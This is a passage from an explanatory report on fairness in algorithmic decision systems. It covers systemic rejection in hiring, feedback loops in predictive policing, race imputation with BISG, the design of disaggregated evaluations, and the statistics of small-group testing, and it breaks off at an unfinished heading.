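The proportions in this example are invented, but they come close to the real figures even though the example assumes no shared software. Rates of systemic rejection alone therefore can't establish that the shared vendor caused the excess. People also stop applying once they get a job, so the group with many applications may include more people whom employers keep turning down.

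Bommasani and colleagues try to address this by calculating the same figures for the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which the companies did not all use one vendor. The independence baseline predicted those results well. After four applications, for example, 28.9% of the fictitious applicants had heard from nobody, compared with a predicted 33.3%, and across all numbers of applications the differences were no larger than chance would produce. The researchers suggest that excess systemic rejection may therefore be a feature of centralized algorithmic screening.

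That inference is weaker than it looks because the experiment used résumés designed to be equally appealing, which removed most of the lasting differences between real applicants. With no unsuitable applicants, results should be close to the baseline whatever method the companies used. The comparison confirms that the formula works for nearly identical applicants, but it does not show how often unrelated employers would all reject the same real person. The experiment also covered only entry-level jobs in the US and counted callbacks, which went to about a quarter of applications. A better comparison would send the same real people through assessments by different vendors.

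The choice of baseline has caused similar problems in research on language models. Models often give the same wrong answers, and researchers have taken this as evidence that the models are too alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the answers of 72 models to 14,042 exam questions, using a baseline that allowed some questions to be harder than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. The same issue arises with applicants, because an applicant who does badly everywhere is like a question that most models get wrong.

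But a baseline that allows for hard cases can also hide a real problem. Jo and colleagues trained 40 models of one type to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Analyzed on their own, the models seemed to make independent errors, because the method treated every case they all got wrong as a hard case. The researchers could see the models' similarity only after adding other types of model that got some of those cases right. The same could happen in hiring if all the data come from one vendor, such as Pymetrics. An analyst who allowed for weak applicants would have to identify them by their Pymetrics results, and so might mistake the vendor's influence for weakness in the applicants.

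Some evidence from medicine suggests that the difficulty of a case doesn't fully explain why several models all get it wrong. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) found in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* that dermatologists' mistakes only partly predicted these shared errors.

For hiring, the main uncertainty is what the game scores measure. If they measure ability to do the jobs, much of the systemic rejection may reflect a poor match between applicants and jobs, and other good assessments would give similar results. If they mostly measure something irrelevant, such as familiarity with games or how someone felt that day, then people are losing many chances because of one vendor's error. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models predict performance, and they acknowledge that this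 limits their conclusions about systemic rejection. The finding of adverse impact is unaffected because it depends only on selection rates.

### How many applications it would take

People who face systemic rejection might do better by applying more widely. To test this, the researchers drew a random sample of 1,000 applicants and asked Pymetrics to run their stored game results through its models. This worked for 939 people and 495 models. Even the person with the fewest recommendations got them from 52 models, or about 11%.

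No one applies for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also tried a more realistic version. They listed the models that had assessed each person, then added every model that shared at least one applicant with any of those. For example, the list for someone who applied for an analyst job would include the consulting model if other analyst applicants had also applied for consulting jobs. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's list and counted how often all the drawn models rejected that person.

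People needed to submit 25 applications for the systemic rejection rate to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had made independent decisions. A recommendation only gets an applicant into the pool that a recruiter looks at, so getting an interview would take more applications.

This simulation is in one way better evidence than the observed rates, because it doesn't depend on who chose to send many applications. But the uncertainty about game scores still applies, since lasting differences between people would also raise the number of applications they need. The 0.1% is an average over applicants. If the person with only 52 recommendations applied to 25 of the 495 models at random, they would still have about a 6% chance of being rejected by all of them.

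Systemic rejection can also lead to further disadvantage. Long unemployment harms people's finances and health, and it makes employers less likely to interview them. A wrong rejection can therefore hurt an applicant's chances even at firms that have never used the vendor.

Employers often use the same vendor. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used algorithms from one firm, HireVue. HR Dive reports that applicants are suing another vendor, Workday, over alleged discrimination by its tools. One advantage of a shared vendor is that its corrections can reach all its clients at once. But a single employer can't detect systemic rejection because it doesn't see what happened to its applicants elsewhere, and in this case only the vendor had the records.

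### How patrols shape crime records

Feedback loops don't require many organizations. One police force is enough, because officers mostly record the crimes they are present to see.

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, and that a patrol in either one has a 10% chance of discovering a crime. For historical reasons, the police have 60 crime records from North and 40 from South. They divide their patrols in proportion to the records:

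| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Records at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Next 1,000 patrols | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes discovered (on average) | 60 | 40 |
| Records afterward | 120 | 80 |

North still has 60% of the records, so it gets 60% of the next 1,000 patrols as well. The new data seem to confirm the old division, even though the districts have the same crime rate. If the police instead send every patrol to the district with the most records, North will have 160 records after the first round and South will still have 40. South will never get another patrol, so the police can't find out what happens there.

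In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyzed mathematically what happens when patrols are sent to districts in proportion to recorded crime. They compare this to drawing balls from an urn, where each color represents a district and another ball of the same color is added whenever a patrol finds a crime. If two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols between them depends on the starting records and on luck. If each district starts with a single record, every possible split is equally likely.

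The process is worse when crime rates are unequal. Ensign and colleagues proved that if patrols find crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, although a fair division would give it about 52%. This happens because each discovery there brings more patrols, which lead to more discoveries.

"Eventually" can be a very long time, however. In their model, the records in the two districts grow on average so that

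(records in the 11% district / its starting records) = (records in the 10% district / its starting records)^1.1.

If each district starts with 100 records, the second district's share reaches 60% only after about 134,000 patrols, and it would take trillions to reach 90%. The share grows faster when crime rates differ more, or when police discard old records so that recent discoveries count for more.

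A real system can have both features. PredPol, a commercial program that US police departments have used, predicts crime from earlier incidents in the same place and gives recent ones more weight. According to Ensign and colleagues, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland, California, using police records and an artificial population whose drug use matched public health data. In the simulation, the program kept sending officers back to the same neighborhoods, and its predictions moved far from the true pattern of drug use.

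Ensign and colleagues used the same data to compare the two districts with the most records, which had 609 and 379. They estimated that 3.69 drug crimes a day occurred in the first district and 2.82 in the second, which would justify sending 56.7% of officers to the first. In their urn model, where old records gradually disappear, all the officers ended up in the first district.

The police also learn about crimes from residents' reports, which don't depend on where officers patrol. If reports and patrol discoveries get equal weight, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the first district about 60% of the officers, which is a much smaller error but still above the correct share of 56.7%. This calculation assumes that residents report crime equally reliably everywhere, which may be optimistic. Drug use is an extreme case because it often has no victim who would call the police.

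### Correcting the loop

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose that the system ignore a larger share of the discoveries from districts that police patrol more often. In the first example, North gets 60% of the patrols, so the system drops 60% of the discoveries there at random and keeps 24 out of 60. South gets 40%, so the system drops 40% and keeps 24 out of 40. Both districts now add the same number of records, and over time the patrols approach an even split. Giving each discovery less weight, instead of deleting some, would have a similar effect.

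The correction only changes the program's input data, so a police force could use it without access to the vendor's code. In simulations of a year of PredPol, the uncorrected predictions varied wildly from run to run, while the corrected ones stayed around the right value, though with a lot of noise.

But it relies on the strong assumption that a patrol discovers crime at the true rate. If officers in North stop twice as many people per patrol, they will find more crime there for the same amount of offending, and adjusting for the number of patrols won't remove the difference. The model also assumes that patrols don't prevent crime. These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they show that an ordinary rule for assigning patrols can go wrong, but they don't measure how much this has happened in any city.

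### Outcomes that nobody observes

Lenders and employers face a related problem, because they only see how a decision turned out for the people they accepted. Refused borrowers and rejected applicants get no chance to show that they would have repaid the loan or done the job well. Similarly, a court learns whether defendants reoffend only if it releases them. Ensign and colleagues list hiring, lending and predictions of reoffending among the areas where this could cause feedback loops.

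Because these outcomes are missing, mistakes against a group can persist indefinitely, while mistakes in its favor tend to disappear. Suppose the lender from the first section, which refuses anyone with a default risk of 20% or more, starts taking applications from recent immigrants. Their true default rate is 15%, and the lender can't tell them apart. If it underestimates their risk, it will lend to them, see the defaults and correct the estimate. If it overestimates their risk at 25%, it will refuse them and get no new data to correct the error.

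This is more likely to happen to small groups. If the lender judges the immigrants by their first 20 loans, there is a 35% chance that at least four of them default, which would put the estimated risk at 20% or higher and end the lending. With 2,000 loans, the chance of an estimate that high would be close to zero. A group that is new to a lender, or that previous lenders avoided, is likely to be judged on only a few loans.

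The usual remedy is to accept some people at random despite a bad score. The lender gains $1,000 from a good loan and loses $4,000 on a default, so 100 trial loans to the immigrants would earn about $25,000 if their true risk is 15% and lose about $25,000 if it is 25%. Either way, the lender learns which estimate is closer. In the interview with Smith, Bana similarly advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants past the algorithm and see how they do, because jobs change faster than the algorithm does.

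This would also help with the Pymetrics models, since training on current staff reproduces past hiring decisions. If a firm hires only people the model recommends, later retraining will reproduce the model's own decisions too.

### Users who leave

People can also remove themselves from the data. If a speech recognition service often misunderstands speakers with a certain accent, some of them will stop using it, and the company will have fewer recordings of that accent to improve it with. Hashimoto and colleagues modeled this process in 2018 and showed that a system that starts out fair can become unfair if developers keep retraining it to minimize average error.

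The earlier example of rules A and B shows how this works. Training chose rule A, which was wrong about 2% of the majority and 30% of the minority, over rule B, which was wrong about 4% of both. Now suppose that half of the minority leaves:

| | Mistakes under rule A | Mistakes under rule B | Accuracy under rule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 minority users | 340 | 400 | 96.6% |
| 250 minority users | 265 | 390 | 97.3% |

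Rule A now makes 125 fewer mistakes than rule B, so retraining is even less likely to switch to rule B, which would serve the minority better. Overall accuracy has risen from 96.6% to 97.3%, although the service works no better for anyone. A separate figure for the minority would still show the 30% error rate, but only for those who stayed. If the people with the worst results left first, even that figure would improve. To measure the failure properly, the company would have to test the service on people who have stopped using it.

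## Choosing groups, units, measures and data for an evaluation

A company that tests its speech recognition system only on current users will not learn how badly the system served people who stopped using it. Choosing whom to test is one of many decisions in a disaggregated evaluation. Barocas and colleagues set out the main ones, from the aim of the evaluation to how much of it to publish. Two competent evaluators can test the same system and reach different findings because they made different decisions.

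### Detecting a gap or explaining it

Koenecke and colleagues, in a study that Barocas and colleagues discuss, found that speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft made many more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers. The errors could have come from either the acoustic model, which deals with sounds, or the language model, which deals with how words follow one another. To investigate the cause, the researchers also compared Black and white people speaking the same words. The gap remained, which pointed to the acoustic model.

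Explaining a gap in error rates between groups requires accounting for other differences between them. NIST's 2019 tests of face recognition found more false negatives for Asian people than for Black or white people. But the time between the two photographs of each person differed between groups, and an older photograph is harder to match. The gap may therefore come partly from the choice of photographs.

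Barocas and colleagues call an evaluation confirmatory if it tests a hypothesis stated in advance and accounts for everything else that could affect performance. This is so difficult that they regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory. An exploratory evaluation can uncover a probable gap, but a further test is needed to confirm it.

### Who tests, when, and which part of the system

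Readers are more likely to trust an outside evaluator, but outsiders can usually see only a system's inputs and outputs, and often only after its release. A developer can test each component before the system harms anyone, but has less reason to publish a bad result.

Testing a single component of a system can hide a gap between groups. A face recognition system has to detect a face before it can identify the person. Suppose it detects 99% of lighter-skinned faces and 90% of darker-skinned ones, then correctly identifies 95% of the detected faces in both groups. An evaluator who uses only pictures with a detected face will find no gap, but the whole system correctly identifies 94% of lighter-skinned people and 85.5% of darker-skinned people.

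A laboratory test also leaves out the people who act on the results. For example, a guard at an office door may overrule the system more readily for some employees than for others, and an evaluator can only discover this by testing at the door.

### Which groups, and by whose categories

Suppose that a face recognition system fails for 12% of people with dark skin and 2% of people with light skin, and that race makes no other difference. If 70% of Black people and 10% of everyone else in the test have dark skin, the system fails for 9% of Black people and 3% of everyone else. Comparing skin tones therefore gives a gap of ten percentage points, while comparing races gives a gap of six. The skin tone comparison is closer to the cause of the failures, but the race comparison shows how they affect a group that already faces discrimination.

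Evaluators also have to decide who assigns people to groups. Official documents may record a gender that a person does not identify with, so asking people is often better. But a recruiter who discriminates reacts to the race that a name or photograph suggests, which may differ from the race the applicant reports. For that kind of harm, perceived race may be more relevant.

The choice of categories also affects the results. The US census data that lenders often use for this purpose put everyone who identifies as Hispanic into a single group, whatever their race. Errors on Black Hispanic people therefore raise the measured error rate for Hispanic people but not for Black people.

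The relevant groups need not be legally protected ones. DeVries and colleagues tested six object-recognition systems on pictures of household items from fifty countries, and all six were less accurate for poorer countries and households. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results both for groups defined by a single attribute and for intersectional groups, though each added attribute leaves fewer people per group.

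### What to count

An evaluator can pool all cases or calculate separate results for each employer, hospital or police force. In the hiring study, most of the racial gaps appeared only when the researchers analyzed each position separately. The best unit is usually the one where someone makes the decision and could change it. A clinic manager, for example, learns little from the average of a hundred clinics.

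The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one case. Suppose a test of speech recognition includes ten speakers from one group. One of them speaks 9,100 words, and the system gets 5% of them wrong. The other nine speak 100 words each, and the system gets 35% of those wrong. The error rate over all 10,000 words is 7.7%, mostly because one speaker contributed 91% of them. The average error rate across the ten speakers is 32%.

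### Matching the measure to the harm

Suppose that a system flags people in two groups of 1,000, and that the predicted outcome is true for 200 people in each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases that the system misses | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| People it wrongly flags | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

If the system is used to detect cancer, the main harm is a missed diagnosis, and group B is worse off. If it is used to detect benefit fraud, the main harm is a false accusation, and group A is worse off. Comparing only accuracy will show no gap in either case.

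The same error can also harm different people in different settings. When a face recognition system controls the entrance to an office, a false positive harms the employer by letting in a stranger, while a false negative harms the employee it locks out. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting failures instead of successes, because readers tend to overlook differences between percentages close to 100. For example, if the share of employees let in falls from 99% to 98%, twice as many are locked out.

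### Whether the test resembles real use

Face detection works less well in poor light, and the drop is larger for people with darker skin. An evaluator who uses only well-lit portraits rules out lighting as an explanation for any gap, but misses the gap that appears at night. Testing every group in several kinds of light solves this problem but requires many more pictures.

Reusing an existing data set is cheapest, but it may contain few people from the groups of interest. The face photograph collections that predated Gender Shades, for example, contained few darker-skinned women. Records from the system's real use reflect the people it serves, but they rarely include everything the evaluator needs to know about them. Recruiting people for the test gives the evaluator the most control and lets participants consent, but it costs the most and can still exclude people. In one project, many people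 with disabilities could not record and upload the speech or video samples that could have improved systems for people like them.

### When nobody recorded the group

All of these comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group. US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race except for mortgages, and many health plans have no race data for most of their members.

The simplest remedy is to ask people which group they belong to, but many decline to answer. About a third of applicants on the US health insurance marketplaces leave the questions on race and ethnicity blank, according to the research organization RAND. Missing answers can distort the results if whether people answer is related to how the system treated them. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 Black applicants and asks about race afterward. If half of the approved applicants answer but only a fifth of the refused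 ones do, the lender has answers from 25 approved and 10 refused applicants, and the approval rate appears to be 71% instead of 50%.

An evaluator can also collect data from people who are not subject to the system's real decisions. Facebook's AI group did this with videos of paid actors, who reported their own age and gender. These labels are reliable, but the results show how a system treats actors, who may differ from its users.

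When neither option works, evaluators often impute race, meaning that they estimate it from other information. The usual method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the steps. The bureau looked up each borrower's surname in a census list of 151,671 names, which gives the racial makeup of the people with each name. It then found the small census area around the borrower's address and combined the two by Bayes' rule:

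P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to race r, and P(g | r) is the share of US adults of race r who live in area g. The denominator sums over every racial group so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

On the census list, 73% of people named Smith are non-Hispanic white. To keep the example to two groups, suppose that the other 27% are all Black, and that a borrower named Smith lives in a mostly Black neighborhood:

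| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people named Smith | 73% | 27% |
| Adults of this race who live in the area, per million nationwide | 2 | 20 |
| The two multiplied | 1.46 | 5.40 |
| Probability for this borrower | 21% | 79% |

Adding the address changes the estimate for a person named Smith from probably white to probably Black. The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This is not quite true, partly because relatives with the same surname often live near each other.

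The method also works better for some people than for others. The surname list covers about 90% of the population, and the CFPB dropped everyone else from its analysis. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the list omits many minority surnames because it leaves out rare names. Minority borrowers are therefore probably overrepresented among those dropped. According to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), BISG also seems to work less well for younger people, possibly because it relies on an old census.

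A recent variant does not need a table of surnames by race. *ℓBISG* (2026) reports that the variant performed as well as the standard method on voter records from Florida and North Carolina. The paper also uses it to predict religious sect in Lebanon, so this kind of imputation is no longer limited to race in the US.

### How imputation errors change the gap

The simplest way to use these probabilities is to label each person with their most likely group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, did this for 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose self-reported race is on file. They used a version of BISG that also includes first names.

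| | Black voters | White voters |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled Black | 280,480 | 82,036 |
| Labeled white | 140,072 | 1,126,267 |
| Labeled something else | 13,273 | 29,865 |
| Total | 433,825 | 1,238,168 |

Xin and colleagues report 73.9% accuracy for Black voters, but this figure is precision, the share of people labeled Black who are Black. The method labeled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as white.

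Suppose that a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, and that labeling errors are unrelated to approval. Leaving out other groups, 77% of the people labeled Black in this table are Black, as are 11% of those labeled white. The approval rates by label would be 64.5% and 77.8%, so the gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 13. In general,

measured gap = (share of Black people among those labeled Black − their share among those labeled white) × true gap.

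Labeling errors are often related to the outcome, which can widen the measured gap instead of shrinking it. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance prices for a standard driver of their age and sex in their ZIP code. By self-reported race, Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Random labeling errors would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap by imputed race was $3.42. This is probably because the method tends to assign people to the largest group in their area. Black voters in mostly white areas, where prices were lower, were often labeled white, so the voters labeled Black were concentrated in areas with higher prices. The effect may be unusually strong here because prices in this data vary only by ZIP code, age and sex.

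An alternative to labeling is weighting, which counts the borrower named Smith as 0.79 of a Black borrower and 0.21 of a white one. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) showed that weighting gives the correct gap only if race and the outcome are uncorrelated, on average, among people with the same surname and address. Discrimination can violate this condition. If a lender refuses Black people named Smith more often than white people named Smith on the same street, weighting spreads the refusals across both groups and underestimates the gap.

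This probably happens in practice. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites data on small business loans from the online marketplace Lendio. Weighting by BISG gave a gap in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when researchers estimated race from photographs. Neither figure uses self-reported race, so the true gap could differ from both.

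The direction of the error has mattered in real cases. The CFPB used BISG in the analysis behind a 2013 settlement of $98 million with Ally Bank over car loans, and Republican staff of a House committee later called the bureau's work "junk science". Two studies of mortgages gave the critics some support, finding that imputed race tended to exaggerate gaps. But the Lendio result shows that errors can also favor the lender.

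Some newer methods replace the assumption behind weighting with a more plausible one. BIRDiE, from *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. This assumption can hold even if a lender treats Black and white neighbors differently. It could still fail if the lender reacts to the name itself, for example by refusing people whose surnames sound foreign.

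### A range instead of a single figure

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) calculates every gap between groups that is consistent with the data. Suppose 100 applicants share a surname and neighborhood, 60 are Black and 40 are white, and the lender approved 70. If it approved all 40 white applicants, it approved 30 of the 60 Black applicants, and the white approval rate is 50 percentage points higher. If it approved all 60 Black applicants, it approved 10 of the 40 white applicants, and the Black rate is 75 points higher. Weighting applicants by these racial proportions would put both rates at 70%.

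In general, if a share q of the people with a given surname and address are Black and the lender approves a share m of them, the share who are both Black and approved must be

at least max(0, q + m − 1) and at most min(q, m).

Adding up these limits over all surnames and addresses gives the narrowest range for the gap that the data allow without further assumptions. The range shrinks when surname and address nearly determine race. Suppose one area has 95 Black and 5 white applicants and 60 approvals, and another has 5 Black and 95 white applicants and 80 approvals. The white approval rate must then be between 10 and 30 percentage points higher than the Black rate, so the evaluator can be sure there is a gap.

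Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 US mortgage applications, using county and income to predict race. The ranges were wide enough to include both zero and the true gaps, which the researchers knew from self-reported race. The data had no surnames, and a county is far larger than the areas the CFPB used, so the ranges for BISG would probably be narrower.

Better predictors of race helped in a test of an algorithm for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Genetic variants that affect the right dose are also strongly correlated with race. Using these variants, the test showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. The test could not determine whether the algorithm favored Black patients over white patients or the reverse. A wide range of possible disparities gives a regulator little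 to act on, but a single estimate from the same data would rest on no more information.

### The privacy objection

People who leave a question about race blank may not want a company to infer their race. Barocas and colleagues note that assigning people to groups can be wrong or stigmatizing, and that the existence of such records can be harmful. Some people may object to an evaluation no matter how useful it would be, and it is unclear who should decide for them.

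An evaluation can use group data without giving it to whoever makes the decisions. A trusted third party could link an insurer's prices to customers' self-reported race and report only the price gap between groups. Xin and colleagues think this would often be more transparent and more reliable than imputing race, and they cite British government work on the idea.

Another response is to avoid labeling individuals. The system in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* represents each person's race as a set of probabilities and produces results only for whole groups.

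Both arrangements reduce the risk of misuse but do not remove it. The third party still has to hold information on individuals, and a 98% probability that someone belongs to a group is almost the same as a label. Even a total can reveal somebody's result if the group is very small. These safeguards also don't satisfy people who don't want anyone to classify them.

### How developers make these choices

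For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) studied 33 people from ten teams at three technology companies. The teams made products such as text prediction, meeting summaries and fraud detection. The researchers interviewed a member of each team and then led workshops in which seven of the teams used the framework of Barocas and colleagues to plan a disaggregated evaluation.

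Many teams found their usual measures unsuitable. A text prediction team judged its features by how often people accepted the suggestions, but one member objected that usage does not show whether the suggestions are good. The team created new measures of quality and of how serious the failures were. On a fraud detection project, specialists wanted a strict model and the business side wanted a lenient one. The team let its customers, the companies running money-transfer services, choose the measure, and nobody consulted the people whose payments the system might wrongly flag.

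The teams also had little contact with the groups their products might fail, so they relied on their own members' experience. When they chose which groups to test, they considered how severe the harm would be, but also how easy a gap would be to fix, how much bad publicity it might cause and which markets mattered most. One team considered giving priority to speakers of British English because that problem was quick to solve, although these speakers are hardly disadvantaged.

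Company privacy rules often prevented teams from collecting data on race or gender. Several teams considered asking their own colleagues for it, but one participant pointed out that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us". Participants wanted their companies to provide a common list of groups to test and a shared store of suitable data. Teams were also short of time, and none of the seven had discussed the evaluation between the two workshops, although the researchers had encouraged them to.

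The study can't show how common these problems are. The researchers recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, so the participants probably cared more about the subject than most developers do, and other teams may do less to evaluate fairness. The study also predates the spread of general-purpose chatbots, which have so many uses that choosing groups and measures for them is probably harder.

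### What evaluators and developers publish

The news organization ProPublica published the data and code behind its evaluation of COMPAS, the criminal risk score, and other researchers used them to challenge its conclusions. Gender Shades restricted its photographs to non-commercial research to prevent misuse. A company that wants to repeat the test on its own product therefore has to build a similar collection, and its results won't be exactly comparable.

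Barocas and colleagues observed in 2021 that developers often publish nothing about their own evaluations. Google's model card for its face detection system was one exception. Published results can also omit the most important choices, as Harver's statement about its hiring assessments does.

For language models, much of the public evidence comes from leaderboards, which rank models by overall performance. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people break down a ranking of 53 models by type of prompt and decide how much weight to give each type. This helps people choose a model for a particular task, but it doesn't show how well the model works for different groups of people. The best model for medical questions could still answer badly when patients write in dialect.

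The user votes behind this ranking are also a weak measure. More than 1,000 prompts in the data were greetings such as "hi there", and users picked a winner in 79% of them, even though the answers were often nearly identical. Breaking these votes down by group would partly measure differences in how people vote.

### What an evaluation has to state

For readers to interpret a gap, or the absence of one, an evaluation needs to state:

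- the version of the system, the components tested and the settings, including any threshold (the reports on British police face search omitted the threshold that police use)
- the groups, who assigned people to them, and how many people had no recorded group
- whether the results pool several employers, sites or jobs, and whether each case is a person, an application or something else
- the measure, its denominator and the harm it is meant to capture
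- where the test cases came from and how they differ from the people the system will meet
- how the evaluator knew the right answer in each case
- the number of cases in each group and the uncertainty of each result
- for imputed groups, the method, its error rates for each group and the assumptions behind the estimated gap

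## Small groups and statistical uncertainty

Evaluators have to report how many cases each group has, because an error rate measured on a few dozen people can be far off by chance. Error rates are often hardest to measure for the groups most at risk, because a group with few examples in the training data usually has few cases in the test data too.

### How far off a measured rate can be

Suppose an evaluator checks 100 people from one group and finds 10 errors. Another 100 people from the same group would probably give a somewhat different figure. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95 out of 100 repeated tests would produce one that contains the true rate. If p is the measured rate and n the number of people, the interval is roughly

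p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Here the interval is 10% plus or minus 6 percentage points, so the true error rate could plausibly be 4% or 16%. Because n is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many people. The formula is also unreliable for very small groups. If a system makes no errors on ten people, the formula gives an interval of zero width, yet a system with a 10% error rate has a 35% chance of making no errors on ten people.

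The cases counted in n also have to be independent. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalyzed the speech recognition data of Koenecke and colleagues, which contains 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as a separate case, the combination of race and gender seemed to matter beyond the separate effects of each. That evidence disappeared when they first averaged each speaker's recordings, although the separate effects remained.

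Comparing two groups takes more people than measuring one. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For 80% power with the usual 5% significance test, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. To tell a 10% error rate from a 15% one, that is about 680 per group. With 100 per group, the evaluator would have only a 19% chance of detecting the gap.

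Testing more people from the majority helps only up to a point, because the evaluator would need about 400 people from the minority even if the majority's rate were known exactly. If the minority makes up 3% of a random sample, the sample would need more than 13,000 people. False negative rates are even harder to estimate, because they cover only people with the outcome. If one patient in ten has a disease, finding 680 sick patients in each group means testing about 6,800 people per group.

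### How quickly the cells empty

Five ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations, or cells. A test of 5,000 people would average 125 per cell, but real populations are spread very unevenly across them. Herlihy and colleagues drew a sample of 5,000 from the records of US hospital patients with diabetes. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were 80 or over, and only six of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 cells in their analysis, eight had fewer than ten people and nearly half had fewer than 25.

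Evaluators often leave small groups out or merge them into a category called "other". Either choice can hide a failure. Merging can do so because the people in "other" may have little in common.

### False alarms from many tests

An evaluator who tests all 40 cells is more likely to find a disparity where none exists. If the system treats every cell alike and the tests are independent, testing at the 5% significance level will produce two false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 87%.

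The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the share of false alarms among the gaps that an evaluator reports. It starts from the p-value of each test, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. With eight tests and a 5% target, the limit is 0.05 × rank / 8:

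| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.01875 | No |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.03125 | No |
| 6 | 0.046 | 0.0375 | No |
| 7 | 0.310 | 0.04375 | No |
| 8 | 0.740 | 0.05 | No |

The evaluator finds the last p-value within its limit, here the fourth, and reports that gap and all those ranked above it, including the third. Without a correction, six gaps would have counted as significant. If the tests are independent, false alarms make up, on average, no more than 5% of the reported gaps. The stricter Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05 / 8 and would keep only the first.

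Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the findings considerably, as it did in the hiring study, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect. With a Bonferroni correction for 40 cells, distinguishing a 10% error rate from a 15% one requires about 1,440 people per group instead of 680.

### Mistaking a lack of evidence for fairness

A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that a system treats a group fairly. Herlihy and colleagues found no evidence that the false negative rate varied between groups of diabetes patients, but the confidence intervals were so wide that they concluded the samples were too small to settle the question.

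Some groups are too small for any result to count as significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the limits. If a system refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members before a test can show that the system disadvantages it, even if the system refuses every one of them, because at that refusal rate all 35 would be refused by chance about 2.5% of the time. If the system refuses half of all applicants, a test can show a disadvantage for a group of ten, but only if the system refuses at least nine members.

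Ferrara and colleagues propose replacing fixed limits, such as a ten-point gap in selection rates, with significance tests suited to each group's size. They trained models on criminal records and census data, using 20 random splits of each data set. For one small group of defendants, the ten-point rule indicated a violation in about half of the splits, while their test consistently indicated none. In the census data, their test detected a smaller gap in a large group that the ten-point rule missed.

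The significance test is better at separating gaps from noise, but its failure to detect a gap for the small group is not reassuring, because a test with little power will usually miss one. Conversely, in very large groups, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Neither result shows whether the gap is small enough to accept.

### Testing whether a gap is below a limit

An equivalence test addresses that question directly. An ordinary test assumes that there is no gap until the data show one. An equivalence test assumes that the gap is at least as large as a stated limit until the data show that it is smaller. The evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and accepts that the gap is below the limit only if the whole interval is. (The 90% interval corresponds to two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.)

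With a limit of five percentage points, four evaluations could turn out like this:

| People per group | Error rates | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Significant difference | Shown to be below five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% and 14% | −3.5 to 11.5 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 10% and 10.5% | −1.7 to 2.7 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 10% and 11% | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 10% and 18% | 5.5 to 10.5 | Yes | No |

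An ordinary test gives the same result in the first two rows, although only the second row provides any evidence that the gap is small. Requiring an equivalence test would also give vendors a reason to test more people, whereas an ordinary test is easiest to pass with a tiny sample. If both groups have a true error rate of 10%, a vendor needs about 620 people per group for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test.

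Someone has to choose the limit before seeing the results, which requires judging how much harm is acceptable. A limit of five points may be tolerable for film recommendations but not for cancer screening.

### Shrinkage towards a common mean

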